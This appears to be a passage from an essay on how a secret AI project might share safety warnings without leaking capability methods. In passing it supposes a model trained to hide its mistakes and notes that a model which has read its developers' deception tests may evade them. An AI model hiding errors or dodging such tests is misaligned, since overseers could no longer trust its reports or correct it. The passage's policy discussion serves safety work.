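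Warnings can reveal capability methods too. Suppose a secret project finds that a new way of training a model to plan over several weeks also teaches it to hide its mistakes. Other developers need to know this before they try the same thing. But a warning precise enough to show them what to avoid would also reveal that the method exists and roughly how it works. The project could send the full warning to cleared staff at the main companies and publish only the symptoms and a way to test for them. Developers without clearances could then at least check their own models.

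The project would also have to delay publishing any method of bypassing a model's safeguards until developers had fixed the weakness, as with TETRA's flaws. Published tests can end up in later models' training data, and a model that has read how its developers look for deception may be better at avoiding detection. Keeping the exact test questions secret reduces this risk, as it does for the NSA's benchmark.

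Outsiders who have the published methods still cannot tell whether the programme's model is safe. University researchers might show that a monitoring technique works on last year's public models, but only people inside the programme could test whether it still worked on the secret one.
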